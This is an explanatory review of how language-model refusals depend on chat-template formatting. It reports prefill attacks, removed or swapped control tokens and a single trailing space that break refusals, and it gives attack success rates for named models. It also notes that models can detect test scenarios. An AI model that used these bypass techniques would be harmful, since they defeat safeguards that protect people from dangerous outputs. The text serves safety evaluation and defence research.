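# How Safety Training in Language Models Becomes Tied to Conversation Format

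## How a conversation is turned into text for a model

Chat models are language models that developers have trained to answer people's messages and to refuse requests for seriously harmful help. Software puts a fixed pattern of markers around every message before the model reads it. Changing those markers, or the first words of the reply, can turn a refusal into an answer even when the model and the request stay the same. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on 520 harmful instructions. A second model, acting as judge, found no harmful replies when the instructions were in the normal format, but found harmful replies to half of them when all the markers were removed. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 more recent downloadable models from six providers and got harmful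 answers from every one by supplying the opening words of the reply.

### One exchange, token by token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or special symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it picks an end marker. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that chat models work this way too. A chat appears on the screen as a list of messages, and a fixed pattern called the chat template turns that list into the single sequence the model receives.

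Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers. In the format that Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives for Llama 3, the whole exchange looks like this:

| Position | Token or text | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker for the beginning of the text | Serving software |
| 2 | Marker that opens a header | Serving software |
| 3 | The role name "user" | Serving software |
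| 4 | Marker that closes a header | Serving software |
| 5 | Two line breaks | Serving software |
| 6 | The question | User |
| 7 | End-of-turn marker | Serving software |
| 8 | Marker that opens a header | Serving software |
| 9 | The role name "assistant" | Serving software |
| 10 | Marker that closes a header | Serving software |
| 11 | Two line breaks | Serving software |
| 12 | The answer | Model |
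| 13 | End-of-turn marker | Model |

The user writes only one of the thirteen rows. The markers are control tokens, which are special vocabulary items that belong to the template rather than to any message. Software adds the end-of-turn marker after the question, but the model has to produce the one after the answer, which signals the software to stop.

The role name in a header identifies the sender of the message that follows. Most templates have three roles: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for instructions that the operator of the service puts at the start. Some have more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta designed its headers to show the source and destination of each message, because a model that uses tools must send some of its output to a program and some to the person. The template for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models adds a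 "developer" role and splits the assistant's output into channels, including one for reasoning and one for the final answer.

Positions 8 to 11 are the assistant header, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model's own writing begins right after it. Hugging Face warns that without this header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The header and the end-of-turn marker before it (positions 7 to 11) make up what *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the template region. The paper singles out this region because its tokens come after the user's question. Information in these models flows only forward along the sequence, so the markers at positions 1 to 5 come too early to hold anything about the question. The five tokens in the template region are the same in every conversation, but the model's internal activations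 at those positions can carry a summary of what the user asked, and the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of them.

Templates differ from model to model, even between models that started out identical. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built from the same Mistral 7B. One marks speakers with role names, while the other only brackets the user's message and has no assistant header, so its template region is just the closing bracket. Details as small as line breaks are part of Llama 3's format, and software that adds the beginning-of-text marker twice can make a model perform worse. Safety does not seem to depend on any single part of the template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed template components in stages, using models trained to imitate another model's outputs. No single component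 accounted for the safety these models had lost, and the effect of removing the role markers varied from model to model.

### How training teaches refusal inside the template

Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Further training turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Most of this training uses three methods.

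Supervised fine-tuning shows the model conversations with good replies already written in. For safety, that means harmful requests followed by refusals. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ ln P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where x is everything before the reply, template tokens included, and y_t is the reply's t-th token. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the model answer, given all that came before.

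Developers usually sum the training loss over the assistant's replies alone. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of open training data, multiplied each token's loss by 1 inside the replies and by 0 everywhere else. Developers still do much the same. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the ordinary chat version of that model learned from every assistant turn, while the reasoning version learned only from the last turn and the reasoning that led to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason that the model should learn to write replies, and that predicting users' questions wastes training signal. Its sample code for Llama 3.1 starts counting the loss after the assistant header, so the model learns to write only text that follows a header, not the header itself.

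In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the chat model towards replies that score well. The chat model trains on replies it generates itself. It learns to refuse because the reward model scores a refusal above a harmful answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses comparisons but does not need a reward model. Each training example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. In safety data, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is a harmful answer. DPO needs less compute than the usual form of RLHF because it generates no new replies during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview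 for engineers, points out.

Developers combine these methods in recipes that have grown over time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the early recipe behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at about 10,000 supervised examples. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, plus about a million preference pairs, and by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training. According to the same textbook, every stage after pretraining relies on the template. A model therefore learns to refuse just after a particular header, and ordinary safety training gives it little direct practice at refusing anywhere else. Its refusals may not depend on the header, however, since models often generalise well beyond their training format.

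### Prefill, and who controls which tokens

A prefill is an opening for the assistant's reply that someone other than the model writes and the model then continues. With a prefill, someone else writes the beginning of row 12 in the table above. In Struppek and colleagues' notation, the model normally samples its first token from P(· | x), where x is the input. If someone fixes the first k tokens, y_1 … y_k, the model starts at token k+1 and samples it from P(· | x, y_1 … y_k). They call k the prefill depth. The sequence contains no record of who wrote the first k tokens.

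Most uses of prefill are harmless. Hugging Face's example supplies the first few characters of a JSON object (a structured data format that programs can read), so that the model continues the data instead of starting with an introduction. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a help page written for the company's 2024 models, recommended a single opening brace for the same purpose, and a character's name in brackets to keep a role-play on track. The company's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, also lists resuming an interrupted reply and avoiding unnecessary refusals among the things people used prefill for. Attackers used the same technique to get around refusals of dangerous requests.

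Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a prefill can supply the start of either the reasoning or the answer. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer first closes the reasoning block, so the model can't reason any further before it continues, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open. These are quite different tests, and a prefill result for a reasoning model is hard to interpret without knowing which one the testers ran.

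Jiang and colleagues have a compact notation for what an outsider might alter. They write a prompt with one message as

b + r1 + m + e + b + r2,

where b opens a turn, e closes it, r1 and r2 name the user's and the assistant's roles, and m is the message. An ordinary jailbreak, meaning a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, changes only m. Altering the template means changing or deleting the other parts. A prefill adds a further piece, s, after r2.

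Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights controls all of these pieces. They can swap the template, leave it out, or write as much of the reply as they like. Struppek and colleagues add that a person running the model locally can also switch off the filters a company might place before and after its own model. Any remaining protection has to come from the model's training. Templates can also go wrong by accident. OpenAI tells people who build their own serving software for gpt-oss that they must reproduce the template themselves, and that the model will not work correctly without it.

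With a hosted service, the customer sends a list of messages with roles, and the provider's software writes the template around them. Providers differ in how much else they let the customer control. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues could remove the template from GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud service, but found no way to do so with Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. They could still supply the start of the reply on all three. For its newer models, Anthropic now rejects requests that end in a partly written reply.

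### Two measures: KL divergence and attack success rate

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Take the first token of a reply to a harmful request, and sort all possible tokens into three groups: those that begin a refusal, those that begin to comply, and everything else. Say the aligned model gives these groups probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the base model gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Then:

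- refuse: 0.96 × ln(0.96 / 0.10) ≈ 2.171
- comply: 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.60) ≈ −0.068
- other: 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.30) ≈ −0.054

The sum is about 2.05 nats. Two identical distributions would give zero. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. With the base model first, the same numbers give about 2.63 nats.

Real measurements use the whole vocabulary instead of three groups. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took a harmful request with a harmful answer already written out, and calculated the divergence of the aligned model from the base model at each token of that answer. They found that the changes in the model's predictions were concentrated in the first few tokens. RLHF typically maximises the reward minus β × D(current model ‖ starting model), where D is the same divergence and a larger β keeps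 the model closer to the starting model. A large divergence shows only that the predictions changed. Training for tone or layout also changes them, so the measure needs to be paired with a behavioural test.

The usual metric is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a stated condition, such as a missing template or a ten-token prefill. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests with an attack, and call the share measured without an attack the harmfulness rate. The hard part is deciding what counts as a harmful answer.

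The simpler method is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if there are none. This is less crude than it sounds because refusals were very uniform, at least in older models. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues gave it. The alternative is to have a judge model read the reply and assess the harm. Jiang and colleagues scored the same replies both ways and found that the results can differ widely. For Vicuna, an early open chat model, with its template removed, phrase matching gave a success rate of 90.6% and the judge 40.4%. Presumably many of those replies neither refused nor helped the attacker, as one would expect when a model can't identify whose turn it is. Phrase matching can also underestimate harm. When the testers supplied a short affirmative opening to Gemini, phrase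 matching gave 70.2% and the judge 83.5%, so at least 13% of the replies contained a refusal phrase but were still rated harmful by the judge. Where the two methods disagree, the judge's figure is usually the better measure of harm, while phrase matching measures how many replies lack a refusal phrase.

Evaluations need rules for judging replies. Struppek and colleagues used two judges and counted a success only when both found the reply seriously harmful. The judges saw the request and the text the model wrote, but not the prefill. The number of attempts matters at least as much as the judging rules. Their most lenient measure treats a request as answered if any of 115 attempts succeeds. By that measure, one version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests even without a prefill. That figure isn't comparable to a success rate from a single attempt, but their comparison with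 the baseline is fair because the baseline also got 115 attempts.

A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so careful studies report over-refusal too, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports tests across 60 languages in which gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The refusal figure needs some care, because the harmless requests were close copies of harmful ones with the dangerous part replaced, and human raters agreed that they were harmless only 65% of the time.

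## Measuring how far into a reply the safety training reaches

An ordinary safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. A model can pass it perfectly and still have almost no protection a few words into its reply. Qi and colleagues explain why with a simple factorisation. If x is a harmful request and h is a harmful answer with first token h_1, the probability that the model writes h is

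P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1).

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor stays at 1. The ordinary test measures only the product, so it can't distinguish a model that avoids harmful content throughout its reply from one that only avoids it at the start. Qi and colleagues say a model has shallow safety alignment if training changed the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal.

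They measured this depth in three ways: comparing the aligned model's predictions with the base model's at each position, giving the base model the opening of a refusal, and giving the aligned model the opening of a harmful answer. Their models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, are old now, but researchers still use the procedures.

### Comparing the two models at each token

The comparison uses KL divergence and needs a base model, the aligned model made from it, and a set of harmful answers that neither model has to write:

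1. Collect harmful requests. Qi and colleagues took 330 from HEx-PHI, a benchmark with 11 categories of harm.
2. Get a harmful answer to each one. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety training through fine-tuning.
3. Give both models the request and the first t−1 tokens of the answer, and record the probabilities each assigns to token t.
4. Compute D(aligned ‖ base) at that position, move one token along and repeat.
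5. Average over all the answers at each position and plot the result.

In both model families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was concentrated in the first few tokens. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next word much as the base model does.

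The method needs no judge and no sampling, and it gives a value for every position. But it requires the next-token probabilities of both models, which in practice limits outsiders to models with downloadable weights.

It is also easy to read too much into the low part of the curve. Suppose that at some point in a harmful answer the base model gives a 0.1% chance to a token that begins a refusal, and the aligned model gives it 5%, with all other tokens scaled down to fit. The divergence is

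0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.999) ≈ 0.15 nats,

which would hardly show on a plot that starts near 2. If the same 5% chance came up at every token, though, the aligned model would have a 92% chance of turning to a refusal within 50 tokens, against 5% for the base model. A late divergence of 0.5 therefore leaves room for quite strong protection. Averaging by position makes this worse. A refusal would most naturally begin at the end of a sentence, and the average at position 30 mixes a few sentence ends with many tokens in the middle of a word or phrase, where any two competent models would agree.

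Qi and colleagues describe their curve as showing that the model uses most of its KL "budget" on the first tokens, a term from research on the KL penalty in RLHF. This description is loose because the RLHF penalty averages over replies the model generates, and nearly all of its replies to harmful requests are refusals. Divergence in the middle of a harmful answer therefore barely affects the penalty.

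### Whether the early peak is about safety

A more basic objection to the KL curve is that its peak might have little to do with safety. Chat models open their replies differently from base models whatever the question is. Bach and colleagues plotted the divergence for ordinary instructions from the public Databricks Dolly dataset next to the curve for harmful requests, and both declined over the first 20 or so tokens. Instruction tuning alone seems to produce the same shape. Qi and colleagues acknowledge earlier work outside safety by Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between aligned and base models fade as a reply gets longer. Xiao Zhang and Ji Wu had found that fine-tuning adapts a model's topic and style mainly at the beginning of a text.

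Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. The most frequent were an end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets and other punctuation, so a good part of the difference between the two models concerns layout. Harmful requests produced more of these tokens than harmless ones, with about 45 against 30 in the first three positions and about 35 against 25 from position 15 onwards. This might point to a component specific to harm, but the two sets of conversations differed in another way, since the harmful ones included a forced opening and the harmless ones apparently did not. The base model was also Llama 3.1 while the aligned model was Llama 3, so some of the gap may come from the change of version.

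The objection holds for the peak. We would expect a high divergence at the first token from any chat model, so it is poor evidence of where safety training acted. The objection is weaker against the claim about the rest of the curve. An aligned model should not differ much from its base model late in a harmless answer, but it should late in a harmful one, because it ought to be stopping. Low divergence late in a harmful answer is therefore at least a warning sign, subject to the arithmetic above.

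A better comparison would replace the base model with one that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The two models would then differ little in style and layout, so the remaining difference would be closer to the effect of safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Sonnet 5, describes tests on one such model, a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards against harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had only the public base models to compare with, as did Bach and colleagues.

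### Giving a base model the opening of a refusal

If a few opening words carry most of the safety, then supplying those words should make even an untrained model look safe. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the two base models with short refusals, letting them continue, and measuring how many of the 330 requests still got a harmful answer:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
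|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no prefill, the aligned version of Llama gave harmful answers to 0% of the requests, and the aligned version of Gemma to 2.1%. With the longest opening, Llama's base model came within about two percentage points of its aligned version, and Gemma's did slightly better than its aligned version. With only an apology as the opening, both base models still gave harmful answers to about 14% of the requests, presumably because a writer can apologise and then help anyway. Adding "but I cannot" prevented most of those remaining harmful answers.

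Qi and colleagues' explanation is that a base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin a refusal generally go on refusing. Safety training therefore only has to make the first few words of a refusal likely, rather than teach the model how to write one.

The experiment on the base model shows that changing a handful of token probabilities is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. It can't show that safety training changes only those probabilities. If the aligned model were protected at every depth, it would get the same scores on the ordinary test, and the base model's results would also be the same, because the experiment uses the aligned model only as a reference. The argument for shallow alignment needs evidence about what the aligned model does when someone removes the refusal opening.

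### Fixing the first words of a harmful answer

The most direct way to measure how far safety training reaches into a reply is to prefill the aligned model's reply with the first k tokens of a harmful answer and plot the attack success rate against k.

Qi and colleagues used the opening tokens of the harmful answers from their KL comparison as prefills. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. Without a prefill, Llama 2 7B Chat almost never gave a harmful answer. With one, the attack success rate, averaged over three runs, was 42.1% at 5 tokens, 51.5% at 10, 56.1% at 20 and 57.0% at 40. Nearly three quarters of the increase comes from the first five tokens. The rise from 20 to 40 tokens is smaller than the variation between runs.

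Without a prefill, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. The aligned model's rate is not far from that when its reply is prefilled with the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer. A better comparison would give the base model the same 40 tokens, which would probably raise its rate above 68.6%. If so, the aligned model keeps somewhat more of its protection than the two rates suggest.

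If 57.0% of replies are harmful, the remaining 43.0% may include refusals as well as replies that are vague, off-topic or only moderately harmful. A reply with a score of 4, for example, counts as a failed attack. The curve therefore measures serious harm, and measuring how often the model recovers and refuses would require a separate count of refusals.

The KL curve and the prefill curve seem to measure related things. When Qi and colleagues trained the model further on safety recovery examples, the divergence over later tokens rose and the attack success rate with a 40-token prefill fell to 4.5%. The prefill curve is better evidence about safety because it measures what the model writes, and the objection about style and layout doesn't apply to it. It also needs no base model, so researchers can use it on a hosted service if the company lets customers supply the start of a reply.

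### Longer prefills

Forty tokens is only a sentence or two. Many later studies have stayed in this range. *SafeThinker* (2026), which proposes a defence, repeats the procedure with 10, 20 and 40 tokens, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which also proposes a defence, uses 5 to 25. Curves this short can't show whether a model that doesn't refuse at first will refuse later in the reply.

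Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the test to 2,500 tokens. Strong aligned models rarely write long harmful answers to cut prefills from, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to be misaligned and had it answer the requests in four benchmarks. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then gave the model under test the first d tokens of an answer, let it continue, and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

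On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, 25 tokens were enough to lower refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while a version trained on safety recovery examples still refused 47% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training makes models fail later in a reply but does not prevent the failure.

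The security implications of these results depend on how the harmful text got into the reply. An attacker who supplies 500 tokens of harmful instructions already has those tokens and gains only what the model adds. The results for long prefills are therefore a bit artificial as a study of the prefill attack itself. They are more useful as a stand-in for cases where a cleverly worded prompt has led the model to start a harmful answer on its own. In those cases it matters a lot whether the model will stop partway through, and the results suggest that most of these models would not. The stand-in is imperfect, though, because another model wrote the prefilled text.

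### Results for current models

2026-era reasoning models differ widely in how well they resist a short supplied opening. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests after such an opening, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to about 80%. A developer can evidently train and deploy a model that resists this kind of opening. But the openings were no longer than about a sentence, so the result doesn't show how Haiku would behave at the depths where Sonnet 4 gave way.

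Among the large developers, Anthropic publishes prefill results for its own models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 already had a section on prefill susceptibility, and its 2026 cards report a score for each new model. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was more susceptible than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, though the rate remained low in absolute terms. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, puts Mythos 5.1 slightly above Claude Opus 5 in susceptibility and below both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. These comparisons show no steady improvement from one release to the next.

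These scores come from a very different kind of test. An investigator model holds simulated conversations with the model under study and can insert text as if that model had written it. The September card covers about 4,100 of these sessions. A judge model then scores the behaviour on a scale that goes up to 10. Anthropic warns that the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

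More importantly, the published score covers only what Anthropic calls full-turn prefill, in which the investigator inserts complete harmful turns earlier in the conversation and the model then writes a new turn. The rest of this section is about partial-turn prefill, in which the model has to continue an unfinished reply. Anthropic describes the partial-turn technique as more powerful and says it has not been generally available to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6.

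The full-turn test is probably easier for the model because a new turn begins with a new assistant header. Zhang and colleagues found that re-inserting the header in the middle of a harmful reply brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% refusal. A low full-turn score is therefore reassuring about the attack that customers can actually carry out, but it gives little information about how deep the model's protection goes within a single reply. The score may overstate customers' access, because some of the sessions with Mythos 5.1 also included prefilled reasoning, which commercial users can't supply.

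### What a sound measurement needs

The tests described so far differ on almost every choice that affects the result:

| Test | Text supplied | Depth | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 to 40 tokens | The top score of five from a GPT-4 judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long harmful answers from a misaligned GPT model | Up to 2,500 tokens | No refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens |
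| Brůna and colleagues | Short affirmative openings | About a sentence at most | A model judge rates the new text as sufficiently harmful |
| Anthropic | Complete harmful turns in the model's name | Whole turns | A judge model's score, up to 10 |

Numbers from different rows are not comparable, and even similar-looking tests can give different results for the same model. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Bach and colleagues report a prefill success rate of 23.0%, while Qi and colleagues got 42.1% to 57.0%. To find out whether a new model is safer than an old one, researchers have to run both through the same test.

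**Source of the harmful text.** Two prefills of equal length can be quite different tests, because 40 tokens of real instructions commit the model much further than a friendly opening sentence does. A model might also resist a prefill because the style differs from its own, which would make it look safer than it would be in the middle of a harmful answer it had written itself. Brůna and colleagues think Haiku's resistance may partly reflect an emerging ability in Claude models to detect that someone has altered the conversation. Models can also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found signs of this in about 6% of its transcripts for Sonnet 5, including one where the model's reasoning identified a scenario with prefilled text as a probable evaluation. One partial remedy is to use harmful text from several sources, including a version of the tested model with its safety training removed,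 and check whether the results agree.

Tests should cover depths from zero to well past any that the developers trained on. Qi and colleagues' recovery training used harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, and their test stopped at 40, so the very low attack success rates afterwards applied to depths covered in training. Attacks succeeded much more often in a test at 500 tokens, on a different model with the same kind of training. Results should also be reported separately for each depth and model. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports that its defence lowered the average attack success rate over five models and five prefill lengths from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the five models stayed at or below 5.5%, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

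The judge should not see the prefill, or it may count the testers' words as the model's. Brůna and colleagues removed the prefill before judging, and one of them rescored 100 replies by hand, agreeing exactly with the judge on 92. This check is useful, but all 100 replies came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was both the judge and one of the three models under test. Their scale is helpful here because it has a middle category for replies that contain more than a sentence of harmful material before the model stops.

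**Length of the continuation.** A model that has a 1% chance of starting to refuse at each token will do so within 50 tokens about 39% of the time and within 300 tokens about 95% of the time. It would look mostly unsafe in Zhang and colleagues' 50-token window and mostly safe in a 300-token window, even though it writes 100 tokens of harmful text on average before it stops. Neither result is wrong, but it is better to let the model finish and record where the first refusal comes and how much harm precedes it.

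A report of the results also needs to include the sampling settings and the system prompt. Qi and colleagues left the system prompt empty for their prefill tests because this generally gave higher attack success rates. That is reasonable for testing a worst case, but a product with a safety-minded system prompt might do better.

**Harmless controls.** A model could do well on every test above by breaking off whenever a reply contains words it didn't generate. Ordinary over-refusal tests would miss this because the model writes its replies from the start. In tests of that kind, Zhang and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B refused 14.0% of the prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark, and hardly any ordinary maths or coding questions. The matching control is a harmless request with a harmless answer cut off at the same depth, which the model should continue. Struppek and colleagues ran a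 related check, comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks with and without each kind of prefill, since a prefill that damages the model's answers in general could lower the measured harm even if safety training played no part. Alarming but legitimate text, such as the middle of a safety manual or a crime novel, would also be worth testing, because a model that stops there is reacting to vocabulary rather than harm.

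## Testing whether refusals survive a changed template

A prefill test leaves the template intact and changes what comes after it. The reverse test leaves the reply empty and changes the template. Testers send a model the same harmful request, word for word, in several formats, then compare how often it refuses and how often a judge finds the reply harmful. Four formats are especially useful:

- the model's own template, which gives the baseline
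- no control tokens at all, so that the model receives only the request
- a template that belongs to another model
- the model's own template with a small stray change, such as an extra space

These changes happen by accident as well as in attacks. An engineer may switch models and forget to switch templates, or leave a space at the end of a line in a configuration file.

### Missing markers and unfamiliar markers

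Jiang and colleagues tried the first three formats on four open models and on GPT-3.5. The two foreign templates were ChatML, an OpenAI format that marks each turn with special symbols, and Vicuna's, which writes the speaker's role in capitals followed by a colon. In the table, the first number is the percentage of replies with no refusal phrase, and the second is the percentage that a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, classified as harmful.

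| Model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | own template |
| Mistral 7B | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 10.8 / 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | not tested | 86.2 / 77.7 |

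Llama 3 shows the clearest pattern. The share of its replies with no refusal phrase rose from 1.1% to 65.4% without control tokens, but was only 1.3% under ChatML. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatML's markers are not control tokens for any of the open models, whose tokenizers split them into ordinary pieces of text. Llama 3 therefore kept refusing even when the prompt only looked like a conversation. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer from one template to another.

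How well refusals survive a changed template depends on the model. The judge found harm in Vicuna's replies almost as often under ChatML as with no markers. Vicuna and Llama 2 come from the same base model and share a vocabulary, so ChatML's markers become the same sequence of tokens in both. Yet under ChatML, 37.9% of Vicuna's replies were judged harmful, compared with 3.3% of Llama 2's. The difference must come from their later training. GPT-3.5 did as badly with Vicuna's template as with no template, but the reason is hard to determine because the model is closed.

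Mistral, by contrast, was safer with both foreign templates than with its own. One possible reason is that its own template has no assistant header, while both replacements explicitly mark the assistant's turn. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. A second group, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), also swapped templates between models in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. Most of their models gave more harmful replies in a mismatched template, but Mistral did not.

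A model that scores low in a template test can also be much more vulnerable when the changed template is combined with another attack. When the control tokens were removed, Llama 2 was the most robust of the open models, with harm judged present in 12.7% of its replies. GPTFuzzer, a method that generates jailbreak prompts automatically, reached 7.3% on the same model in its normal template. When Jiang and colleagues combined the two attacks, the judge found harm in 83.3% of the replies, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the effects had been additive.

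### Separating harm from confusion

For Vicuna, removing the control tokens looks much more damaging than switching to ChatML when scored by phrase matching (90.6% against 52.3%), but only slightly more damaging when scored by the judge (40.4% against 37.9%). At least half of Vicuna's replies without control tokens contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the judge recognised as harmful.

Phrase matching overstates the harm when a model rambles. The size of the error depends on the model and the format, so there is no standard correction. The error was only about 10 points for Mistral without control tokens and about 15 for Llama 3.

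Phrase matching can also miss refusals that use other words. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports an example from LLaDA, a model that generates text by refining a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On a set of unsafe prompts, matching the openings of the replies classified 53.5% of the replies as refusals, while a judge model classified 97.5% of the same replies as refusals. A changed template could easily change the wording of refusals as well as their number, and phrase matching would then show a loss of safety that had not happened.

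It is better to sort replies into three groups: refusals, harmful answers and everything else. Asking harmless questions in every format is a useful control, as it is in prefill tests, because a model may give few harmful answers only because the format has made it worse at answering any question. A cleverer prompt might then restore its competence without restoring its refusals.

Comparing probabilities can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues measured the probability of a chosen harmful reply with and without the control tokens, and found that removing the tokens raised this probability by a factor of about 10^10, averaged over 50 requests. But a few extreme cases can dominate an average of ratios, and the model will still almost never write a reply whose probability has risen from 10^−15 to 10^−5.

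### One stray character

Lin and colleagues made the smallest change in this group of studies. While working on something else, they accidentally added a single space to the end of Vicuna's template, just after the assistant header, and the model began to answer harmful requests. They then repeated the mistake on purpose with eight open models and 100 harmful requests:

| Model | No refusal phrase, normal template | With a space at the end |
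|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Larger models were also affected, with Vicuna 13B going from 1% to 72%. These figures come from phrase matching, but the researchers read 80 of the replies and agreed with the automatic label on 74. The models remained generally competent with the space added. Mistral's score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%.

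A tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it, so a space that forms its own token is rare in training text and appears only in particular places. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. They suggest that a lone space therefore leads the model to begin a numbered list instead of a refusal. The models' first tokens fit this explanation, since no model opened its reply with a number in the normal template, but many did when the space was added.

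Llama 2 is the exception. It already begins every reply with a space token, so the extra space only supplies what the model would have generated anyway. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instruction examples, but put a space token before each example for one copy. When the template ended with a space, the copy trained with the added spaces failed to refuse 23% of the time, while the other failed 99% of the time. This is better evidence than the token counts because the two sets of training examples differ only in the suspected cause.

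I would expect the list explanation to cover the space and not much else.

The less-than sign raised Vicuna's rate to 91% and the hash sign raised it to 87%. Neither character usually comes before a numbered list. Two spaces, which form a different token, gave 21%, and a tab gave 6%. Lin and colleagues note that characters other than the space more often produced gibberish, so some of those figures probably overstate the harm.

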